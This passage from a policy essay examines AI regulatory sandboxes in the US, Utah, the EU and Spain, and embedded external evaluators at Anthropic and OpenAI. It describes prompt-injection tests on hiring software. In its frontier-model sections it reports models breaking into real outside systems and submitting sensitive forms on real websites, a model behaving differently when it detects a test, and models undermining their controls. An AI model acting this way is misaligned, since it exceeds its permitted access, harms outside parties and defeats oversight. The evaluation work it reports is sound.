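- *Health and safety*, which includes death, injury and substantial harm to health.
- *Economic damage*, which the bill defines as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer".
- *Unfair or deceptive trade practices*, as federal consumer law defines them.

The definition of economic damage is narrow. It would clearly cover a fire started by a household robot, but probably not a customer's savings lost by investment software. Privacy violations and discrimination are not separate categories, so an agency could consider them only where they amount to an unfair practice or endanger someone's health.

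Participants have to tell consumers about the risks, report harmful incidents within 72 hours and file reports at the beginning, middle and end of each waiver. Consumers can still sue for damages.

The bill has not become law. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists its last action as referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

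### Experiment or deregulation?

Supporters argue that old rules block useful products for reasons unrelated to safety, and that companies need to know which rules apply to them. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House office, told senators that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty". The chip designer Arm said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, that a transparent waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation.

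Cruz says that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that conduct which is illegal without AI will remain illegal with it, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This is true only of the laws that the waiver leaves in place. The waiver itself lets a company do something for which the government could punish its competitors.

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

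Much of the bill's text supports this reading. It covers any production method that uses AI "in whole or in part", so a meat-packing plant with an AI scheduling system could ask for relief from a workplace safety rule. Each year the director would send Congress a list of regulations to amend or repeal, and could include any that should go "for any reason". Congress would consider the list under a fast procedure, with two hours of debate in the House. The programme's stated purposes are to develop AI, create jobs and expand economic opportunities. They do not include learning about risks, which is the first purpose in Utah's statute.

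Some checks on deregulation would remain under the bill. Courts could review agencies' decisions and the renewal of waivers, and a repeal would need a vote in both chambers. An agency with enough staff could also refuse dangerous requests and give its reasons publicly. But an agency with few staff and many applications could easily miss a deadline, and the bill treats a missed deadline as approval. The critics are right that the bill could lead to broad deregulation, but whether it does would depend heavily on the director.

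### Does anyone else have to test the system?

None of the three statutory texts requires a safety test by someone other than the applicant:

| Text | Outside safety test required? | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's statute | No | Regular audits by the office |
| Utah's process for healthcare AI | Yes, for new proposals | Not needed |
| Doctronic agreement | No | Doctors review renewals |
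| Texas statute | No | Approval by the relevant agencies |
| SANDBOX Act | No | Agencies seek advice from technical experts |

An audit or an expert opinion can be valuable, but neither necessarily involves anyone attacking the system.

In practice, Utah asks for more testing than its statute requires. The office asks for a version of the product to red-team, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* say that third-party evaluators it approves will vet new proposals. Because this is only policy, the office could drop it if applications piled up, and its slides mention about 40 new proposals. The simplest remedy would be to require outside testing by statute and let the office decide how extensive it should be.

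### Why a waiver is worth more than advice

The waiver lets Doctronic use software to renew prescriptions in Utah. If the company had asked only for advice, a lawyer at the licensing division would have told it that the state's rules don't allow this, which it presumably knew.

The savings could also be large. If a company handled 10,000 renewals a month and paid a doctor $5 to review each one, the reviews would cost $50,000 a month. In phase 3, with doctors checking 5% to 10% of renewals, the reviews would cost between $2,500 and $5,000. A competitor without a waiver would still need a doctor for every renewal.

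Advice is also easier to share, because a regulator can publish its explanation of a law for every company to follow. A Utah agreement covers one named company and one product, so a competitor can read Doctronic's agreement online but can't rely on it. The SANDBOX Act would let others use waivers requested by the director, but a waiver a company obtained for itself would belong to that company, possibly for ten years.

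This makes admission to an American sandbox a bigger decision than admission to one that offers only guidance. It lets a company do something otherwise illegal, may give it a lead over its competitors, and gives it a chance to influence the permanent rule. One mental health company told TechBuzz News (2024) that the more it showed Utah's officials, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy".

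## How do sandbox results turn into safety standards?

A sandbox test helps the company involved straight away. It helps other companies and the public only if someone records the result, passes it on, and changes guidance or a rule because of it. In Utah, the office that runs the sandbox can recommend a new law to the legislature itself. In the EU, a finding may have to pass through six documents:

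| Document | Who decides what goes in | Effect on other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Test record | The company and its testers | None |
| Exit report | The national authority, with input from the company | None, though they can learn from it if it is public |
| Annual report | The national authority | None, but it goes to the AI Office and the AI Board |
| Guidance | The national authority, the Commission or the AI Board | Not binding |
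| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, then the Commission | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity |
| Amended law | The European Parliament and the Council | Binding |

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARLA*, a model of how regulators learn from AI tests, that a company can change its tests within days or weeks, while national guidance can take months and changes to standards or to the Act take years. By the time a European standard reflects a lesson from a test, the company may have rebuilt the system that was tested.

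### What can get lost on the way

Suppose the Portuguese company's testers find the language gap described earlier, where hidden instructions work on 25% of the English CVs and none of the Portuguese ones. Every maker of hiring software would benefit from knowing this, because a company that tested in only one language could easily miss the problem.

Gaps in testing are the first limit on what a sandbox can contribute to standards. In the EUSAiR pilot, Covenance, the Italian start-up with the data protection assistant, had to pay the full cost of running its model during the tests. According to Buscemi and colleagues, this limited the scale of the testing and therefore how far anyone could generalise from the results. No data protection specialist took part either, so the testers wrote the questions themselves and had to assume which answers were correct.

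Records can also be unclear. Buscemi and colleagues write that the Configurator, software for sandbox testing, generated the test environment for Covenance, but the earlier paper on the Configurator reported that the testers ran the tests outside the software and imported the results. The two papers share authors and appear to describe the same pilot. An official reading a short summary several years later would have little chance of working out what happened.

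The exit report can then filter out more of the results. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a joint draft by the sandbox participants, which gives the company some influence over the wording. Without the company's consent, the authority can't publish the full report, and even the Commission and the AI Board can't read it. The Portuguese company might agree to a sentence about "improved resistance to prompt injection" but not to the figure of 25%.

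The AI Act also protects trade secrets and other confidential information. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact hidden text would help people attack other products with the same weakness. But a company could also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing results. A sensible compromise would be to share the wording only with authorities and testers, but publish the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate so that other companies know what to test for.

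Each authority must send the AI Office and the AI Board an annual report on its sandbox, and publish the report or a summary. The authority chooses which lessons to include, so the problem with English CVs could appear only as a general remark about multilingual systems.

Even a detailed annual report is of limited use if the authorities measure different things. One might report that 5% of attacks succeeded, and another that attackers succeeded against 40% of their targets. These could be the same result, because an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Readers couldn't tell whether the results matched without knowing how many attempts each target received. The shared data format built for the EU pilots would help, provided authorities adopt it.

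The Covenance pilot's reporting format is also worth copying. Testers reported jailbreak results with and without the product's guardrails, so the authority could separate the weakness of the underlying model from the protection users get.

It is also difficult to decide how widely a finding applies when turning it into guidance. Buscemi and colleagues warn that a robustness result for a financial chatbot may be of little use in judging a diagnostic tool. An authority could reasonably use the CV finding to advise companies to test every supported language separately, but it would be a mistake to tell them all to expect more problems in English.

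Researchers can also easily credit a sandbox with a change that would have happened anyway. During the Covenance pilot, the EU had not finished its code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, so it was unclear how to apply the company's main duty. The Commission published the code in June 2026. Buscemi and colleagues treat this as an example of rules adapting at the European level, but they give no evidence that the pilot influenced the code, which was already in preparation.

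One finding from the pilot could change the rules for sandboxes themselves. If participants have to pay to run their own models, sandbox results could reflect what richer companies can afford to test. EUSAiR would refer this to the AI Office, which could consider shared computing or cost-sharing. The authors say that without a clear way to escalate it, the finding would remain "an anecdote in a single exit report".

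Many useful results never enter this process. Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, for example, worked with researchers outside any sandbox to test its customer chatbot for bias. The bank's customer service team wrote more than 100 test cases in three languages, covering 11 categories such as age and country of origin. The researchers found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter blocked some legitimate requests that mentioned certain groups while allowing very similar requests that mentioned others.

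The bank decided to correct the problem. The Act did not require it to tell a regulator, because formal reporting is mostly for serious incidents. Other banks could well have the same problem, and they know about this case only because the researchers published it.

### Where the harmonised standards stand

The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. Committees of experts draft them and the national standards organisations vote on them. The Commission then decides whether to list a standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect. A sandbox finding can therefore fail to reach a standard if no committee member knows about it, or if the committee considers it too specific.

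Deckenbrunnen and colleagues reported in 2026 that companies still lacked the sector-specific standards they need to apply the Act. One draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness, so it should eventually help settle how much testing is enough.

There is little sign so far that sandbox findings have shaped these drafts. Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the early steps with real pilots, but they had to use a prospective example for the step from national authorities to European rules because, they explain, the evidence it needs does not yet exist in mature form.

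The national sandboxes are unlikely to contribute much to the first standards because of the timetable. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, its first participant may not enter until November 2027. If the project then takes six months and the exit report takes two more, the report will arrive in July 2028, seven months after the duties for hiring software begin. The sandbox's first annual report will be due at about the same time. Countries that open their sandboxes early could produce results sooner, but the sandboxes will probably influence later revisions more than the first standards.

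Deckenbrunnen and colleagues might not see this as a failure. They argue that nobody can remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that some of it is useful because it makes engineers, lawyers and officials work out together what a requirement means in practice. If a standard fixes the details too early, it may fit new systems badly and stop this process.

Some prefer standards with a common core and flexible details. For hiring software, the core could require testing for hidden instructions in every supported language and reporting the number of attempts. The choice of attacks could stay open, because attackers will keep finding new ones.

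This approach is good for test methods but less convincing for pass marks. A company deciding whether to launch needs to know whether a 5% success rate is acceptable. If the standard never sets a limit, each authority has to answer this hardest question itself. The paper does accept that legal certainty should remain the long-term aim, and that the value of uncertainty doesn't excuse vague rules.

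### Spain's sandbox and its guidelines

Spain is the best available case because it has already run a sandbox for high-risk systems and published detailed guidelines afterwards. It adopted the legal basis in November 2023 and opened applications in December 2024. The organisers received 41 proposals, selected 12 high-risk systems and started work with the participants in April 2025, according to *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025), the introductory guide in the set published by AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI.

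The agency published 16 guidelines in December 2025. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, presented them as a product of the sandbox (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). AESIA (2025) calls them "the result of the work, learning and experience of this regulatory sandbox".

According to the introductory guide, the organisers had written earlier versions of the technical guides before the project began, to help participants understand the Act. One of the pilot's aims was to check whether they were useful. The participants, outside advisers, potential supervisory authorities and a group of 40 experts then contributed to the published versions.

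It is therefore more accurate to say that the participants tried out the guidelines and helped revise them than to say that the guidelines came from their results. This is still a worthwhile use of a sandbox, because if 12 companies follow a draft guide and most misunderstand the same page, the agency can rewrite that page before thousands of others read it.

### What the guidelines say about testing

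AESIA's *Guía solidez* (2025) covers robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working properly when its inputs are unusual, contain errors or come from an attacker. It tells the provider to:

1. decide how robust the system needs to be and how to measure this
2. plan experiments
3. run them and record the data and results
4. compare the results with the chosen measures
5. interpret them, including how they change over time
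6. decide whether the system is robust enough, and go back to an earlier step if it isn't.

One worked example is a system that estimates whether a complaint to the police is false. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks how the system responds. The purpose is to make sure that a few words can't cause the system to dismiss a genuine complaint.

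This is a cheap and useful test for accidental sensitivity, but a random change can alter the meaning of the text. In a 200-word complaint, the tester would change ten words. If one of them was "not", the meaning could be reversed, and the system would be right to change its answer. Random changes are also a poor measure of resistance to deliberate manipulation, since someone trying to fool the system would choose the words carefully. The guide treats resistance to attacks separately and refers readers to the guide on cybersecurity.

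The robustness guide also notes that this kind of test only covers cases close to the ones tested. It recommends testing as widely as possible to find where a system is weakest. For speech recognition, for example, the data should include different accents, background noise and technical vocabulary. Providers should also give the organisations that use a system a way to notice when its performance declines.

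AESIA's *Guía ciberseguridad* includes annexes on who should have access to a high-risk system and on training for its providers and users. The robustness guide cites it for the advice to keep the test environment identical to the real one, so that a product doesn't pass its tests and then fail in use because the configuration is different.

AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* provides self-assessment checklists for 12 requirements, including robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. A company uses its answers to write a plan for meeting the Act. The checklists could save a small company a lot of preparation, but a self-assessment will not reveal a fault that nobody in the company has thought of.

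None of the technical guides that the introductory guide matches to legal duties is mainly about red-teaming. The Portuguese company would still have to decide for itself who should attack its ranking tool and how many times.

### Can anyone trace the guidelines to the participants?

The clearest link is in the introductory guide, which says it helps to answer some of the most common questions raised during the sandbox but doesn't identify which of its explanations do so. The examples used throughout the guides, such as the police system, an insulin pump and a tool for promoting employees, are hypothetical, so the 5% test illustrates a method and is not a result from one of the 12 systems.

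In the guides, standards mostly influence the sandbox, and much of the technical content comes from sources other than the pilot. The robustness guide draws on international standards and names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for evaluating accuracy and robustness. AESIA's *Guía documentación técnica* (2025) lists existing international standards on AI management, risk and bias. One of the pilot's aims is to contribute to European standardisation, but the introductory guide gives no example of a contribution.

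None of this proves that the participants had little effect. They may have persuaded the agency to delete an unworkable step or explain a confusing one, but readers could not tell from the final version. AESIA could show what changed and why by publishing the earlier versions beside the final ones, with a short reason for each major change, and it would not have to identify the companies. It plans to update the guidelines as standards develop, so it could start with the next edition.

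The guidelines offer non-binding recommendations until the harmonised standards arrive, so Spain has reached the fourth of the six documents. A company in another member state can read the guidelines, but its own authority doesn't have to agree with them.

### Why regulators might learn little

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, doubts that sandboxes teach regulators much. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), she reviews ten years of sandboxes for financial technology and finds that the limited research mostly measures benefits to participating companies, such as funding and patents, and doesn't show whether regulation improved.

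Her first reason is that the participants are unrepresentative. Companies volunteer, so the regulator learns nothing about those that designed their products to comply from the start or those that claim the law doesn't apply to them. The regulator then chooses among the volunteers, often without clear criteria.

Sandbox participants are few and may not be typical, which is a strong objection to using a sandbox to estimate how common a problem is. If 3 of Spain's 12 systems had failed a robustness test, nobody could conclude that a quarter of all high-risk systems would fail it. But it's a weaker objection to using a sandbox to find faults in a rule. If one competent company can't work out what "human oversight" requires, the rule probably needs explaining, even if that company is unusual.

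Regulators can also choose participants they might learn from. According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, *Getting Regulatory Sandboxes Right* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2026) discusses the potential to reduce legal uncertainty as an important admission criterion. The Commission's rules include a similar criterion. Choosing participants this way makes the sample more informative, but it still leaves out companies that would rather not show a regulator their system.

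Allen's second reason is regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts an industry's interests above the public's. Even without bribery, a regulator that gets most of its information from companies may gradually adopt their views, especially if the technology is complicated and the regulator has few experts of its own. In a sandbox, the regulator has also chosen the companies and is partly responsible for their success, so it may become their "cheerleader".

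Her evidence includes research by the law professor Doug Sarro on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Regulators there tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from traditional finance or had already seriously harmed consumers. If AI regulators behave the same way, they will spot a data leak but miss a new kind of failure.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that capture is a danger, including in standards committees, where better-resourced participants may favour what is convenient to build or sell over stronger protection of people's rights. They recommend technical tools that record how the company and the authority interpreted each requirement and how those interpretations changed. Such a record would make capture easier to detect, but only if someone outside the sandbox can read it. Independent experts also help, as long as some of them have no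 commercial interest in lenient rules.

The third reason is that regulators may not share what they learn. An authority that wants its own companies to succeed has little incentive to tell other authorities about those companies' problems. Allen compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, which happened partly because financial regulators failed to discuss risks that crossed the boundaries between them.

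The AI Act requires annual reports and gives every member state a seat on an AI Board. These are improvements on the financial sandboxes, many of which had no common reporting system. But the reports won't necessarily be useful. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, consider national authorities' autonomy over their sandboxes part of a "major coordination problem".

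Allen also argues that regulators could learn much of this with fewer resources. She cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which found that regulators can answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without testing a product on real customers. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. A regulator might learn as much from an advice office that only talks to companies.

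That is probably true of legal questions, such as whether a chatbot counts as a medical device, but less true of hidden faults. A conversation with the developer would not have revealed that the chatbot in Singapore leaked confidential information in Mandarin, because the developer presumably didn't know. To find such faults, the regulator needs test results, which it could also get from an independent laboratory without running a sandbox.

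In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, is more hopeful than Allen but shares some of her doubts. Ahern thinks sandboxes can give regulators valuable evidence about whether new products fit the existing rules and whether those rules need to change. She also notes that sandboxes take a lot of resources and help "the chosen few, not the many".

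Some of the most optimistic work comes from people who help to build sandboxes. *MARLA* was co-written by an official from the Commission's AI Office and Antonino Rotolo, who coordinates EUSAiR, according to the CybeRights policy note. Rotolo also co-wrote the paper by Novelli and colleagues. These writers know the practical problems from experience and are open about several of them, but they have an interest in the idea succeeding.

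On the current evidence, Allen is right that nobody should assume regulators learn from sandboxes just because they run them. Her argument applies most strongly to programmes that relax rules, because the public then bears extra risk and regulators may learn nothing in return. The EU's sandboxes leave the rules in force, so if their regulators learn little, the main loss is time and money.

### Would companies choose the most lenient sandbox?

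If authorities differ in expertise, they could apply different standards under the same law. Suppose one authority has its own engineers and asks for 300 attacks on a ranking tool, while another has two lawyers and only reviews the documents. Both could conclude that the tool is sufficiently robust, but the second conclusion would have much less evidence behind it. Each authority would then repeat its approach with the next company and perhaps write it into national guidance.

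EU member states already differ in their experience with sandboxes. By Ahern's count, 19 of the 27 had a sandbox for financial technology in 2024. A lack of expertise, staff or money may partly explain why the other eight did not.

Like the European Parliamentary Research Service, Ahern worries that companies would then shop around, which she calls "sandbox arbitrage". Governments might encourage this, because they see sandboxes partly as a way to attract AI businesses. An authority that insisted on thorough red-teaming could lose applicants to one that didn't, and then feel pressure to ask for less.

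The protection from fines is the best reason for a company to look for a lenient authority. The protection applies throughout the Union, so the Portuguese company could in principle get lenient advice abroad and rely on it at home.

The Act also gives companies less reason to seek an easy sandbox, because it offers participants no exemptions or presumption of conformity. Ahern thinks this may put companies off applying. A market surveillance authority could still order a company to correct its product later, and a weak test would leave any fault it missed for customers or attackers to find.

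Arbitrage between national sandboxes is so far only a prediction under the AI Act. Ahern's review of national preparations up to June 2025 found differing approaches and identified arbitrage as a risk. In May 2026 only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), so companies had almost no choice of sandbox.

Even once there are more sandboxes, it will be difficult to tell whether a company chose a foreign authority because it is lenient or because it is faster, works in English or knows more about medical devices. Someone would have to compare how authorities treated similar products, which is hard because companies can keep the full exit reports private.

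The AI Office could get around this by sending the same invented case to several authorities. The case could describe a ranking tool with a few known faults, and each authority would say which tests it would require and what it would tell the company about human oversight. Large differences in the answers would show where common guidance is most urgently needed. The AI Office could do this before most of the sandboxes open.

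## Can sandboxes test the most capable AI models?

Sandboxes have so far mostly tested applications, which use AI for a particular task such as ranking job applicants or writing clinical notes. Some of these applications run on a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but the sandbox seldom examines the model itself. In Britain's AI Airlock, for example, NHS England checked whether its hospital summaries changed when it replaced one Claude model with another. The project did not investigate whether either model could help someone attack the hospital's computers.

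### Why sandboxes mostly test applications

Most sandbox authorities have a narrow remit. A medicines regulator can decide whether a chatbot is a medical device, and Utah's licensing division can decide who may renew a prescription. Neither is responsible for finding out whether a general-purpose model would resist its developer's control. Singapore's testers worked across many industries, but the ground rules called for testing whole applications rather than models on their own.

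Testing frontier models also takes unusual skills and a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example from the release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further. It ran this training itself and asked outside experts only to review its methods, because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". The experts' comments led to changes in the procedure. OpenAI has an interest in running such tests itself, but its explanation is plausible, and a sandbox authority with two lawyers could not even have reviewed the methods.

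The dangers may also spread beyond the trial. Utah could at first limit Doctronic's prescription software to 250 patients, so an early mistake would have harmed only a few people. Such a limit helps much less with a model that can break into the computers of people outside the trial. It does not help at all once a developer has published a model for download, because no authority can recall the copies.

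Timing matters too. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, long before release.
- Risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
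- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

Apollo's business is testing models, and it wants deeper access to them, so it stands to gain from this argument. The argument still seems right, and it applies to any sandbox that admits a nearly finished product. An EU sandbox can start earlier because the AI Act also lets participants develop and train systems under supervision, but a frontier developer would then have to show the authority much more of its work.

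### When the test environment fails

A regulatory sandbox for frontier models would depend on isolated computing environments, and their isolation can fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

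A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company considers much less severe. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and some of these websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and reported that the real-world impact was minimal.

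A sandbox plan that limits users and requires incident reports would not have prevented any of this, because neither measure closes a network connection. An authority that admits a frontier model should have someone other than the developer check the isolation before the tests begin and monitor outgoing traffic while they run. The plan should also specify who can stop a test and who warns the owners of any outside system the model reaches. These precautions are needed even if the developer is liable for damage, because compensation comes only after the harm.

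Some of these dangers would arise before any sandbox project began. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the cause arose long before the final version was developed, so testing that version could not have caught it.

### The AI Office's sandbox

The EU may eventually get a sandbox that is closer to the frontier. Alongside the national sandboxes, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows the AI Office to create one for the whole Union. It would take systems for which the AI Office is the only supervisor. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), these are mainly:

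- systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another company in the same group
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The exceptions include AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, and systems used by police forces, border authorities and regulated financial institutions.

A developer that trains a general-purpose model and turns it into a chatbot could therefore apply. If the Portuguese company builds its ranking tool on someone else's model, it has to use a national sandbox. A medical device would stay with the national authorities even if its maker had trained the underlying model.

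This sandbox would still admit systems rather than models. A project on a chatbot could reveal a lot about the model inside it, but the plan would be about the chatbot. The sandbox would be an awkward fit for a model that the developer uses only for its own research, and Apollo expects some of the worst risks to come from that kind of use.

In a January 2026 comment on the proposal, the law firm CMS expected the AI Office to run the sandbox from 2028 onwards. If that is still the plan, the first exit reports are unlikely before late 2028.

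SMEs and small mid-caps, the companies just above the SME limits, get priority. This fits poorly with the sandbox's remit, because training a general-purpose model is expensive and few small companies do it. The small companies that most need free advice usually build on other companies' models, so their systems don't qualify and the priority doesn't help them. A start-up with 100 employees, its own model and several hundred million dollars from investors could qualify and get priority.

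Giving smaller companies priority matters little unless sandbox places are scarce. In that case, it could conflict with safety, because the AI Office might have to admit a minor model ahead of one that is far more capable and more dangerous. One remedy would be to reserve some places for the systems with the most serious risks, regardless of company size, and apply the priority to the rest.

### What government institutes do

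Governments also have specialist institutes for testing frontier models, including the UK AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a survey of AI companies' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and several private evaluators. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of o3, one of its leading models of 2025, and the versions it was considering for launch.

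According to OpenAI's account of its external testing, testers of cybersecurity and biological risks used GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards, so they could separate what the model could do from what the safeguards stopped it doing. Some testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on a test. A sandbox authority examining a hiring tool would rarely need either kind of access.

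A government institute can develop expertise that most sandbox authorities lack, and it can compare models from several companies. But OpenAI describes its work with the two institutes as collaboration. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one, as does a commercial testing firm that hopes for more work.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

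In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. Both companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators.

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

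Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

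METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than deleting the evidence silently. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion, and another expert might have drawn a different one from the same evidence.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

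OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, evaluations or internal use, and whether anyone would notice.
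- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to assess OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

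Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

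The restriction on internal models seems the most serious, because a major reason to embed evaluators is that they can examine models before release. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its developers, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but not the public.

Apollo has a different difficulty. It can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder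 of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, seems right that the company chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but that the terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

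The terms have nevertheless improved in a year. The contracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. An evaluator that controls its report, subject to redactions, is in a stronger position, at least where it can explain what is missing.

### How the arrangements compare with a sandbox

| | EU national sandbox | Government institutes, by OpenAI's account | Embedded evaluators |
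|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act | Collaboration with the developer | An agreement with the developer |
| Who can refuse? | The authority can reject an applicant, and companies need not apply | The developer | The developer chooses the evaluators and decides on access |
| Who may publish? | The authority, but the full exit report needs the company's consent | OpenAI reports findings "where possible and relevant" | The evaluator, subject to redactions |
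| Developers covered | Any eligible provider that gets a place | Developers that cooperate | Anthropic and OpenAI, under the agreements described here |

METR can publish a report on Anthropic that the company dislikes, so in this respect an embedded evaluator is freer than a sandbox authority. But the authority can suspend a test it considers too dangerous, while an evaluator relies mostly on persuasion and publicity.

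European law makes it harder for a frontier developer to avoid outside testing altogether. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, by two METR staff members (Kodama and Chen, 2026), summarises the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories have to engage independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The evaluators need enough computing power, staff and information, and the Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, has to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

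A national sandbox authority can take three months just to decide on an application. A frontier developer could complete a four-week external evaluation (twenty business days) and release the model before getting a place in the sandbox.

The Code still leaves the developer to engage the evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported concerns that this affects independence, and found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One measure under discussion would prevent an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for the evaluator to notice when one company skips a test that its competitor runs.

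### A private channel or a burden?

Frontier testing requirements do not apply to most small companies. According to Kodama and Chen, California's main law on frontier AI applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its stricter duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's threshold for its safety requirements is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but the Portuguese company would still fall far below it.

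The sums involved are also affordable only to a very rich company. The consulting firm Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Judged only by who pays for scrutiny, the richest developers would be worse off than everyone else.

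The companies are also helping to decide what this scrutiny involves. According to Anthropic's announcement, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI has already published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. This is sensible if publication would help attackers, but an independent body might allow less time than the company that has to make the repair. OpenAI told NPR that it hopes to use its experience to help establish industry-wide best practices.

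The evaluators aren't regulators, so this channel is less direct than a sandbox, but it could still be influential. Few people have evaluated a frontier model with internal access, and a government drafting a standard will probably ask those who have. If they recommend a secure room on the developer's premises, a liaison team and several weeks of computing time, Anthropic and OpenAI will already have all three, while a start-up training its first model above the threshold will have to arrange them.

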